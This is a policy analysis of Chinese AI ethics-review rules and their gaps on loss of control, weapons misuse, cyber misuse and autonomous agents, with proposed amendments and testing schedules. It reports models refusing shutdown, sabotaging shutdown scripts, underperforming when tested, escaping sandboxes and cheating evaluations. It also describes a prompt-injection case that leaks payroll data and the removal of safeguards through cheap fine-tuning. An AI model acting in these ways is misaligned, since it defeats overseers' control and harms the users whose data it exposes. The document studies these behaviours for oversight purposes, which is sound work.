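Article 15(3) of the 2026 AI Measures is more specific and calls for checks on robustness, user intervention, and plans for monitoring and emergencies. In Geopolitechs' translation, a robust system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference. That is a large part of safety for a driverless car in fog. But robustness doesn't help if the system has learned to pursue a goal its developer never intended, and would then make the system harder to disrupt.

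The check on intervention comes closer to addressing loss of control. But it covers only whether users can intervene in a system's "basic operation", and a chatbot user can often do little more than close the window. The wording doesn't mention the company that runs the servers or public officials, and a model in training has no users. "Basic operation" could mean just switching the system off, or it could include changing its goals.

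Read literally, the newer text requires only that the plans exist. Article 15(2) of the 2023 Measures goes further and requires emergency plans to be "scientific, appropriate, and operational". A committee can still apply that higher standard, because the 2023 Measures fill gaps in the newer text.

Even an off switch is hard to judge from a written plan, and Article 15(3) doesn't require a company to demonstrate one. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a blue book on AI safety governance from the research institute under MIIT, describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite explicit instructions to allow it. At that rate, a single demonstration to the committee would succeed 93% of the time, and ten in a row would all succeed nearly half the time. The committee would need to see about 40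 to have a good chance of catching the fault.

Other safety questions are further from the official criteria, as the table shows.

| Safety question | What the Article 15(3) checks would reveal | What a test would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model deceive its testers? | Very little, since a deceptive model could pass them all | Mislead the model about whether it is under test and compare its behaviour |
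| Could it copy itself to another machine? | Perhaps whether anyone would notice | Put it in a sealed network with access to its own files and a spare computer |
| Does it hold dangerous knowledge? | Nothing directly | Have specialists question a version that doesn't refuse |
| Does it accept being shut down? | Whether users have a way to stop it | Order many shutdowns in the middle of different tasks |

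CAICT's researchers know about such tests. Their blue book describes work by Anthropic and others that misled a model about whether it was in training, under evaluation or in public use. It also describes "honeypot" tests, which disguise a check for hidden abilities as a routine task. These methods matter because some models behave more safely when they can tell that they are being tested. According to research that CAICT cites, this happened in reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. A developer's report that its model behaved well in testing is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

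### Who could stop the work

A committee can suspend or end a project over any kind of hazard, but it learns of new risks mainly from the project leader. Officials could also intervene under the Progress Law's ban on dangerous research, but they would first have to find out about the research.

Zhou Hui (周辉), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the most dangerous AI development. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, which summarises his essay, reports that he finds authority under the current rules unclear.

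All these powers work only while the developer still controls the model. If outsiders have downloaded a copy, no committee can get it back.

### Loss of control

An AI system that escaped human control could threaten public order and people's lives. That risk is enough to bring a project within Article 2 of the 2026 AI Measures, but only if the team takes it seriously. Most developers of a new language model would honestly say they don't expect it to escape. They would apply for review because the training data contains personal information, so the committee would receive an application mostly about privacy.

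The file must describe how the team will test the system, but it doesn't have to include any results. An AI specialist on the committee could probably tell a serious test plan from an empty one, but would have no official standard to compare the plan with. CAICT calls the available means of identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate.

The review also comes too early, because a committee reviews a project before it starts, and deception or resistance to shutdown shows up only in a trained model. Expert re-examination wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a research model that plans and acts by itself counts as a listed autonomous system only if it is for a setting with safety risks, but a loss of control could begin in an ordinary data centre.

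### Biological and chemical misuse

A drug company that trains a model to design toxic molecules for cancer treatment will know that it needs a review. The developer of a general chatbot that has learned the same chemistry may not see the risk, and the developer is required to assess only the chatbot's expected application.

None of the three AI entries on the re-examination list mentions biology or chemistry. A laboratory that used AI to design a dangerous organism would need the second review under the general list's entry on new species, but the company that supplied the design software probably wouldn't.

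A review before training could check at least one safeguard. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, as one of its proposed countermeasures to weapons misuse (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The application to the ethics committee must list data sources, so the committee could ask how the company filtered them. Filtering wouldn't remove the risk, because a model can also search outside documents while it answers, and TC260 warns that extremist groups could exploit this.

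The committee would need a chemist or a biologist to judge anything beyond the data, but the 2026 AI Measures don't require one. A pharmaceutical company's committee might have the right scientist anyway, while a chatbot company would have to invite an adviser, who can't vote. The members' duty of secrecy would also matter, because a detailed account of what the model got right could help an attacker.

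The Chinese government takes at least part of this hazard seriously. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". It appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this risk, according to AI Safety in China. Three days earlier, CAICT had released a 58-page report on AI safety that didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse.

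### Cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is the easiest of the four hazards to test, but it may also be the one a committee is most likely to miss. Article 2 doesn't mention computer networks. A team building a coding assistant could regard it as an ordinary office tool and never apply for review, even though the assistant might write software that shuts down a hospital.

A committee could ask for the kind of evidence CAICT published in the same November 2025 report. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

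A committee could read these results without being able to write an exploit itself. But it would have to decide alone whether 32.7% is acceptable, because neither set of measures gives a limit. It would also need recent results, because a review that relied on findings from 2025 would now be badly out of date. That year PACEbench, a test by Shanghai AI Lab and other Chinese institutions, found that none of seven leading models could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, and concluded that the models didn't yet pose a significant threat in practice. By August 2026, AI Safety in China was reporting that risk indices on Concordia AI's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

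This review is better done after training, when the tests take days rather than months. The CAC could also use the Cybersecurity Law to act against an actual attack. The AI provision added to that law in 2025 created no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, so it doesn't require them to run such tests beforehand.

### Harm from autonomous agents

Ethics review is better suited to AI agents than to the other hazards, because much of the evidence is in the design. A committee can read a plan and see whether an agent may send money or delete files without a person's approval. It can also check who can interrupt the agent and whether logs record its actions. These questions fall under controllability and traceability, and a lawyer or an ethicist can follow them.

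The committee could also draw on detailed guidance about AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the state planning body issued joint opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has begun to treat agents systematically as a subject of governance in their own right. TC260 has published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

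The review can miss an agent's risks because they depend on what people connect to it. Suppose a company passes review for an agent that books business trips. A customer then gives the agent access to its payroll system, and a malicious instruction hidden in a hotel's website leads the agent to send out salary records. The developer's committee approved an agent for booking trips, and the customer may never have needed a review because it only bought and connected a product. The developer's project leader can't report the new risk without knowing what the customer did.

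### A training run with unknown results

A hypothetical private company in Shenzhen plans to train a general-purpose language model with several times the computing power it used for its last one, and nobody at the company knows what the new model will be able to do. The company will use the model internally and then release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

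At the proposal stage, the project leader applies for review because the training data includes personal information. In the application, the leader can truthfully list the model's dangerous capabilities only as "unknown". According to CAICT's blue book, very large models develop abilities that smaller ones never showed, and nobody can predict which ones will appear.

The committee could refuse a project because its risks are unknown, but it would have to refuse most ambitious AI research for the same reason. It would be more useful to send the plan back and require the researchers to run tests during training and pause if the tests give specified results. The rules permit this, and a committee with a strong AI specialist might think of it. This committee instead asks about copyright, privacy and discrimination, and approves the plan on 11 January 2027.

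Outside experts may also review the project, since the finished model could influence public opinion. The company could perhaps avoid this review by relying on the exemption for registered AI. If a panel does meet, it will be because the model could influence opinion, and the experts may never discuss chemistry or hacking.

The training run starts on 1 February and ends on 30 April. In the eighth week, a saved copy of the unfinished model can break into a test network that its predecessor could not. If the engineers test this copy on the network, the project leader should recognise that the risk has changed and report it, and the committee can then suspend the run. But the approved plan schedules safety tests for May, so the engineers don't run the test and the leader has no result to report.

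**Internal use.** On 3 May the company's programmers start using the model as an agent to write and run code. The public can't use it yet, so generative AI registration doesn't apply. Ethics review applies if this use counts as technology development, which seems likely when the programmers are building the company's next model.

The application described a model for public download and didn't mention an agent with access to the company's own systems. Going beyond what the committee approved is a violation, so the leader should ask the committee first. Many companies would probably see this as ordinary testing and wouldn't ask.

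In late May the planned safety tests reveal the hacking ability and show that the model gives usable advice on making a toxin once someone has removed its refusals. The leader now has to report a serious change in risk. The committee can then meet and require the company to restrict internal access, keep the weights private, or offer the model only through its own servers, where the company can watch for misuse. This would be the most valuable meeting of the review, but neither set of measures schedules it, so it happens only if the company runs the right tests and the leader reports the results.

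**Open release.** Suppose the leader decides that the refusals are good enough and doesn't report the results. The company publishes the weights on 14 June, and anyone can download them. If the project is on the re-examination list, its first follow-up review is generally due by 11 July, four weeks after the release. If it isn't on the list, the committee may not review it again until January 2028.

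The 2023 Measures give the committee an earlier chance to ask about release, because Article 9 requires an applicant to explain how it will announce its results. For an AI model, that could reasonably include publishing the weights. The committee could have limited its January approval to training and required a new application before release. After 14 June it can still end the project, but that would not affect the copies of the weights.

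Releasing a model in stages gives a developer more time to find problems. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was released in stages. The ethics rules neither require nor prevent staged releases.

### Does ethics review amount to safety review?

The review's broad scope is one reason to think it could cover AI safety. Article 2 has no threshold for computing power or number of users, so it can cover a small model trained on virus genomes that a rule for very large models would miss. It also applies to research that a company never sells. The review begins before development, the committee can suspend the work, and follow-up reviews continue for as long as the project does. Article 20 of the 2023 Measures also requires the project leader to report when changes in the "external environment" may have altered the risks. A new method for removing a model's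 safeguards could count as such a change, even if the company's plan stayed the same.

The 2023 Measures also let a committee examine anything else it considers necessary, so a committee could already require a test for deception and refuse a project without one. Some official sources already treat loss of control as an ethical matter, including the study by MIIT's research institute that lists it among the ethical risks of AI.

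The argument that the review doesn't reach AI safety is that a committee can skip loss of control without breaking any rule. The 2023 Measures define an ethical risk circularly, as one identified "from an ethical perspective". This definition doesn't exclude loss of control, but it gives committees no reason to look for it, and a committee may see it as a problem for engineers.

The triggers for closer review also depend more on a system's intended use than on its capabilities. A simple program that adjusts a hospital's oxygen supply by itself belongs on the re-examination list, while a far more capable model for office work might not. Intended use is a sensible guide to danger for ordinary medical or industrial products, but a poor one for a general-purpose model, because its most dangerous use may be one the developer never planned.

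On balance, the reasons to doubt that the review reaches AI safety are stronger. A committee may ask for almost any safety test, but a company that competes on speed has little reason to fund an expensive test that it can lawfully omit. The system probably does cover AI agents, because reviewers can judge much of the risk from a written plan. It has the legal scope to cover dangerous knowledge and hacking, but not the required evidence. It is weakest on deception and loss of control, where a careful reading of the file could leave the committee overconfident.

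### The safety work at TC260

Chinese institutions are working on these hazards, but mostly outside the ethics system. TC260, which works under the guidance of the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC maintains its influence in this field through the annual updates.

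The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024 with an official English text, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces. It separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) notes that this version already included the possibility of AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans.

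Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, went much further on severe harm. It described the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the danger that criminals would use open models to train malicious ones. For extreme situations, it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control". An appendix put human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and called for people to make the final decision at critical stages. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

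Sheehan and Singer find parts of it thin. For open models, the proposed countermeasure is essentially to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. They also note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that priority to change.

Version 2.0 differs from the ethics rules in how it grades risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, which depend on the application scenario, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. The re-examination list doesn't use level of intelligence as a criterion, but under version 2.0 a more capable model can get a higher grade even if its intended use stays the same.

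Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, the framework treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk and discusses models that cheated on evaluations or refused orders to shut down. An appendix on agents recommends that each one have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and human approval for high-risk actions. It also recommends that companies retiring an agent withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. A review committee could use much of this as a checklist.

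Under Version 3.0, checks would also be stronger than in an ethics review. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft the framework, told state television that it combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a CAC official admitted that compliance testing still needed work and said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

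The frameworks aren't binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn them into standards and regulation faster than the United States would, but the early standards and guidelines mostly don't cover severe risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that the country's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, addressed current harms. TC260's September 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies don't explicitly address what the newsletter calls frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models.

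### The CAC and CAICT on loss of control

Senior officials spoke more openly about loss of control in 2026. President Xi Jinping used the term 失控 ("loss of control") in a speech at the World AI Conference in July. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but finds it unclear whether he used the term as AI safety researchers do. AI Safety in China reported in September that the CAC had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI. Days later, after warnings from American AI researchers, a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

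CAICT's position matters most for ethics review because it advises MIIT, the ministry that leads on AI ethics. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because it considered them common but fairly mild. It rated loss of control as medium to low because, although the harm could be very severe, it considered that harm unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

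This ranking is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget among reversible harms. It works less well for an irreversible harm, because preparation has to be finished before the technology matures. A ministry that followed the ranking would have little reason to put loss of control near the top of an ethics committee's agenda.

Since then, CAICT's January 2026 blue book has discussed shutdown refusals and deception at some length. On 10 February, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT may not keep using these tests. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding wrote in his newsletter ChinAI that the first benchmark, in April 2024, covered power-seeking by models, but that an update a year later reported only on hallucinations. For now, CAICT, an institute under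 MIIT, has tests for several of the hazards that ethics committees struggle to judge, but a developer can pass MIIT's ethics review without using any of them.

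## Proposals to add controllability or catastrophic-risk review

An ethics committee may ask for a shutdown test or a chemistry test, but no rule requires it to. Several groups in China have proposed ways to make AI developers check for severe harm, but very few of these proposals would use ethics review to do so.

The closest proposal comes from Zhao Jingwu, the legal scholar who thinks ethics review is often a formality. He wants officials to use the results of ethics review together with those of a safety risk assessment. Concordia AI suggested in 2023 that ethics review could become a tool for AI safety, but didn't explain how. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for the legally simplest change, adding models with dangerous abilities to the re-examination list.

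Other proposals assign risk review to the government. According to Concordia AI, 24 authors called on governments in 2023 to register the most advanced models and evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. Two of them, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on MOST's expert committee on AI governance, which produced the 2021 Norms. So people close to the ethics system already supported capability tests, but they didn't ask ethics committees to run them. More recently, two legal scholars at Tongji University proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models, according to AI Safety in China.

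Four routes could bring safety tests into ethics review or put a similar duty beside it.

| Route | Legal step | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entry on the re-examination list | MIIT and MOST revise the list with other departments | Apparently no published proposal | Registered generative AI may be exempt |
| Safety tests in ethics standards | A standards body adopts them | CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan the standards, but have announced no such tests | Companies could ignore a voluntary standard |
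| Joint use of ethics and safety results | Ministries write a rule that connects the two | Zhao Jingwu | Much research has no safety assessment to connect |
| A national AI law | The legislature passes it | Three groups of legal scholars | No timetable |

### A new entry on the re-examination list

MIIT and MOST can change the AI list without new legislation. Article 21 of the 2026 AI Measures requires them to adjust it as needed, together with "relevant departments". They could probably do so by issuing a short notice.

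The new entry would have to concern an ethical risk. That shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since MIIT's own research institute counts loss of control as an ethical risk.

In March 2025, researchers at a think tank directly under MOST warned that people could use AI to design new toxins or make a pathogen spread more effectively. AI Safety in China (2025) reports that they recommended listing dual-use technologies (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) and registering the institutions and people who work with them. Their advice concerned biosecurity, but MOST could apply the same idea to the list it shares with MIIT.

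Adding an entry to the list of activities that require expert re-examination wouldn't change much for chatbots if companies could still skip that step by registering with the CAC. The registration standard doesn't include tests for weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown. MIIT, which has the power to interpret the 2026 AI Measures, could declare that registration doesn't replace re-examination for the new entry until the CAC tests for the same hazards.

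That declaration could cause friction between MIIT and the CAC, because MIIT would be judging whether the CAC's tests are good enough. The CAC co-issued the measures and would presumably count as a relevant department, so it might oppose the entry. It would be more likely to agree if the entry used tests from TC260, which it guides. The CAC would then shape the tests, and MIIT and MOST would decide when a project needs them. The two sides can work together, as they did on the May 2026 policy on AI agents.

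### Safety tests in the planned ethics standards

According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan standards covering risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and the technical skills reviewers need.

The risk-assessment standard is the obvious place for safety tests. It could direct developers to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks and specify what result should concern a committee, so that different committees would compare results with the same limit. The standard on reviewers' skills could require each committee to include at least one person who can tell a good test from a poor one, which would help with the shortage of expertise.

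MIIT told the August press conference that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards (姜). SESEC expects more ethics standards too, because the 2026 AI Measures rely heavily on them. MIIT has also asked the regions in its pilot to turn their review experience into technical standards, but reviews that don't cover loss of control will provide little experience for writing standards on it.

CAICT already has some of the material in its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. The first results of the year were for agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A committee that judged the agents only by what they write would have missed their difficulty refusing such tasks, which is the more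 serious problem.

Companies could still ignore the finished standard if it were voluntary. An ethics standard would need an incentive like CAC registration, which leads companies to follow the voluntary generative AI standard. MIIT could tell expert panels to reject projects that lack the tests, or a province could write the standard into its own detailed rules, as Article 34 of the 2026 AI Measures allows.

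CAICT could also face a conflict of interest. It is helping to write the standards, runs its own safety benchmark and has said it would explore setting up a service centre. If it set up the centre, it could charge a company for a review, test the company's model and judge the result against a standard it helped write. Article 11 only bars a centre from doing both the first review and the re-examination of the same project. MIIT could also bar whoever tests a model from reviewing it.

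### Using ethics results together with safety assessments

Zhao argues that ethics review rests on social norms that are not legally binding, so its result is a moral judgement about whether the research is reasonable. On this view, an ethics committee isn't the right body to certify that a system is safe. Under Zhao's proposal, officials would receive the results of both the ethics review and a safety risk assessment and use them to choose specific measures.

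Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a model that can design molecules. The ethics committee finds that the model would help small hospitals, but that anyone harmed by its misuse would have no say in the decision. A separate laboratory finds that the model can also design toxins. Based on both findings, officials could let hospitals use the model through the company's servers but forbid the company to release the weights. This arrangement would spare the committee from learning toxicology and the laboratory from deciding how much the benefit to hospitals is worth.

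This division makes good use of scarce experts, but it depends on a safety assessment that often doesn't exist. A public chatbot undergoes one for its registration, but a research model or an internal agent may not. Even the chatbot's assessment leaves out most severe harms. Ministries would have to write a rule specifying who carries out the missing assessment and which official receives both results. For listed projects, part of the channel for this already exists, because MOST has to share ethics registrations with the other departments.

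Zhao would also make ethics review more selective. He would require review committees only in sensitive fields, and apply review to new uses of AI, work with unusually serious ethical risks, and large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. This would exempt many small firms from review, but it could also miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model unless officials treated dangerous capabilities as a serious risk in themselves.

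### The scholars' draft laws

Unlike the other routes, a national AI law could create a clear penalty for skipping a safety test. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the first two have no legal effect, and neither does the third.

Of these groups, the **Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)** has the closest connection to ethics review. The first draft of its model AI law came from a research project on the state of AI ethics review in China, according to DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). But the draft relies mainly on other tools, including a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk work.

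Version 3.0, from March 2025, gave ethics review a larger role. AI Safety in China reports that Article 49 would require public-sector organisations to set up ethics review when they research, supply or use AI. The draft also encourages outside bodies to review projects for small firms. Another article would protect whistleblowers, including those who report deliberate distortion of a safety assessment. This could improve safety as much as a new review criterion would, because an engineer who sees a hidden test result may be the only person able to report it.

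In spring 2026 the group outlined version 4.0. One of its ten changes deals with the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general models that companies build other products on. Developers would have to monitor and assess the risk of a catastrophe caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. Another change extends these duties to cover agents, according to AI Safety in China. The outline doesn't make the duties part of ethics review.

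**The China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL).** Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, drafted by a group that included scholars from several universities, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse of AI. In a 2026 list of research topics, CUPL argues that AI's risks are changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It calls for technical safety standards for the most advanced systems, early warnings, emergency procedures and liability for extreme harm. These proposals also go well beyond ethics.

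Chen Kun of Nanjing University and colleagues released a draft "basic law" on 9 April 2026, a week after the 2026 AI Measures came out. It is 13 pages long, while the other two drafts are about 30 pages each, because it leaves the details to ministries. Its high-risk category includes AI that affects life or safety, AI in critical infrastructure, and systems whose capacity for automated decisions or social mobilisation could cause systemic harm. The last group resembles two entries on the re-examination list. A law like this could give the list a stronger legal basis without changing its contents, but the ministries would still have to add the safety tests.

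None of the drafts is likely to help soon. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an April 2026 state media article that said conditions for a unified AI law were "not ripe". Zhang Linghan, a lead author of the CUPL draft, has argued that AI needs changes across many existing laws, not just one new law (AI Safety in China). Her approach might suit this problem better, because legislators could add a penalty for skipped reviews to the Progress Law much faster than they could agree on a law for all of AI.

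### The case for leaving catastrophic risk to the CAC and the standards bodies

Officials could also leave ethics review as it is and deal with catastrophic risk through other measures. This describes China's current approach more than any published proposal. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The May 2026 policy on agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

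TC260 is also assembling experts. On 20 March 2026, the date on the 2026 AI Measures, it announced a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and one of his deputies comes from CAICT. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (AI Safety in China). An ethics committee in a medium-sized company can't match the group's expertise, and having hundreds of committees try would be wasteful.

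China has also begun to draft a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which would have more force than an ethics committee's advice. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

The main difficulty is that review may come too late. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of their isolated environments and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. None of these behaviors required a public launch, so the CAC's registration procedure could have come too late to prevent them. Ethics review has faults, but it covers research and so could apply before a launch.

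The framework contains guidance for developers at the research stage and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. But it is voluntary, and the working group's published priorities for 2026 include agents and safety guardrails, with no separate item on biological or chemical weapons. Relying only on the CAC and TC260 would leave a gap before launch, at least for now. It makes more sense for TC260 to write the tests and for ethics review to require the results early.

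### How biology divides the work

China already has both ethics review and a separate safety law in biology. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires biotechnology research to follow ethical principles. It also classifies biotechnology research and development as high, medium or low risk, rather than leaving safety to ethics committees. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or file the work with the authorities.

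If a laboratory wanted to alter a flu virus to learn how it spreads, an ethics committee would ask whether the knowledge is worth the danger and whether any human volunteers gave proper consent. The health or agriculture authorities would check whether the laboratory has the right containment level and permission to handle that virus. The law also provides for a list of important equipment and special biological materials, so that officials can trace who bought them.

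Ethics review and biosecurity regulation overlap in places. The Biosecurity Law itself requires an ethics review for clinical research on new biomedical techniques. The exemption from expert re-examination also applies to biology, so a safety permit that covers the ethical questions can replace the panel's review.

Under the Biosecurity Law, an organisation that conducts prohibited biotechnology research can be fined between 1 million and 10 million yuan, or more if its illegal gains were large. The people responsible can be banned from such work for ten years or for life. A laboratory that only skipped its ethics review would face much weaker measures under the Progress Law.

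The regulation of biology supports the view that ethics committees shouldn't be solely responsible for safety. But AI lacks the kind of statute that biology has, which sorts research by danger and requires permission for the riskiest work. Moving catastrophic risk out of AI ethics review would make more sense if a similar law covered that risk.

A permit granted once, at the start, would be less useful for AI than for virology. A virologist usually knows which virus they will work with and can look up the containment level before starting, but an AI developer may not learn what a model can do until after training it. Developing a general chatbot also probably doesn't count as biotechnology research, even if the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

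### A model amendment

The wording below is an illustration of how MIIT and MOST could use the quickest route. Neither ministry has proposed it.

> Research and development of general-purpose AI models that reach, or are likely to reach, a published warning level for assisting biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or for evading human control. This includes further training, internal use as an agent, and release of the model's weights.

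The phrase "likely to reach" needs its own criteria, because otherwise companies would say that their models were unlikely to reach the level. The ministries could presume that a model is likely to reach it if the company's previous model came close, or if the company plans to use at least three times the computing power used for any model it has already tested. The figure of three is arbitrary, and officials should change it as they learn more. Computing power would determine only which companies have to test early, and decisions after that would depend on the test results.

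The warning levels could come from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. For each hazard, it sets a "red line" that a developer must not cross and a "yellow line" that gives early warning. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or use.

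The framework also covers where a model will run, who might cause the harm and what the model can do. This would help a committee, because a model that knows chemistry is more dangerous if anyone can download its weights than if it runs on a server where the company can watch for misuse.

| Stage | What the company submits | What would stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Results for the previous model, data filters and a dated test plan | No tests planned before training ends |
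| During training | Hacking, biology and chemistry results for saved copies of the model | A result over the yellow line without the planned safeguards |
| Before internal use as an agent | Shutdown and deception tests, and limits on the agent's access | The model resists shutdown or hides its actions |
| Before release | Results for a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests, some of them repeated by an outside laboratory | Any result over the red line, or open weights for a model over the yellow line |

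The company should report each hazard separately, because an average could look like progress even when only one area is improving. Concordia AI's monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to the headline in AI Safety in China.

The committee would also need to know how many tests are enough. If a model resists shutdown in 1% of cases, the chance that it obeys 300 shutdown orders in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So if a model obeyed all 300, the committee could be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%. Because a model may behave differently when it notices a test, some of the 300 orders should come during what looks like ordinary work.

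The company would still have a conflict of interest, because it would choose most of its own committee and run most of the tests. Company-run testing is hard to avoid during training, because sending an unfinished model to an outside laboratory creates a security risk. An outside tester could instead work on the company's premises and choose which results to repeat. The tester's fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the company should have to tell the panel if it replaces a tester who has found a problem.

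The rules require private companies to go to their own province for re-examination, and few provinces are likely to have five people who can judge a test for deception in an AI model. But a province can give the work to a service centre, and Article 23 of the 2026 AI Measures does not require each province to use a different one, so several could share one specialised centre. This would also make it harder for a company to find a lenient province.

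Lawyers told Law.asia (2026) that the 2026 AI Measures already expose AI start-ups to compliance risks. The new entry would not affect most start-ups, since they don't train models near the warning levels. A start-up that downloads a powerful open model and trains it a little further is a harder case. This extra training costs little but can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions showed in 2023 that 100 harmful examples and one hour on a single graphics processor could be enough (Concordia AI).

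A start-up could reasonably rely on the original developer's test results if it only trained the model to write better invoices, but it should have to repeat the relevant tests if it weakened the model's refusals or added training data about pathogens. A shared centre could run these tests at a subsidised price, which would fit Article 5's promise of more support for small firms.

### Fitting the review to the pace of releases

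The committee has 30 days to decide and the ministry or province has another 30, so a full review can take 60 days even without an extension. Chinese developers sometimes release new versions about that often. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion in July 2026, and GLM-5.3 was out by 10 September. A company that released a version every two months and sought full approval for each would almost always have a review under way. A follow-up every six months would cover only one version in three.

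Suppose a committee accepts an application on 4 January 2027. It decides by 3 February, and the company applies for re-examination the same day. The province replies by 5 March, and training begins on 8 March after the committee's final approval. The company plans to release the model on 7 June, three months before the first six-monthly follow-up is due on 8 September.

If a test on 12 April gave a result over the yellow line, and that counted as a significant change in risk, the project would need both reviews again, which could last until 11 June. The company would miss its release date because it had tested early. A competitor that waited until June to run the same test would finish training without interruption, so the rule would reward later testing.

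The amendment could reduce this problem by allowing one approval to cover a series of related models, under a plan that specifies the response to each result. If a result reached the yellow line, for example, the company would immediately limit access to 20 named employees and keep the weights private, and the panel would have ten days to check that it had done so. Officials could treat this as a stage in the approved plan rather than as a significant change that needs another 60 days. A result over the red line, or any hazard missing from the plan, would still require the full review.

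The committee would then hold follow-up reviews before a model is used internally as an agent and before it is released, and at least every six months in between. The 2023 and 2026 texts already allow this schedule, because they set six months as the usual maximum interval. The panel's short check would probably need a new rule, since neither text provides for such a check.

A committee that approves applications as a formality could treat test results the same way. The company might submit a table of passes, and nobody would ask what the model had done. To make that harder, the panel could choose 20 tests at random, ask for the full logs and have an outsider repeat five of the tests. If the repeated results clearly differed, the panel would refuse the project and the province would check the company's other approvals.

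Repeating even a sample of five results would have an effect, because the engineers wouldn't know in advance which five. A province could also give outsiders useful figures by publishing how many results it had repeated and how many didn't match, without naming a company or revealing anything that would help an attacker.
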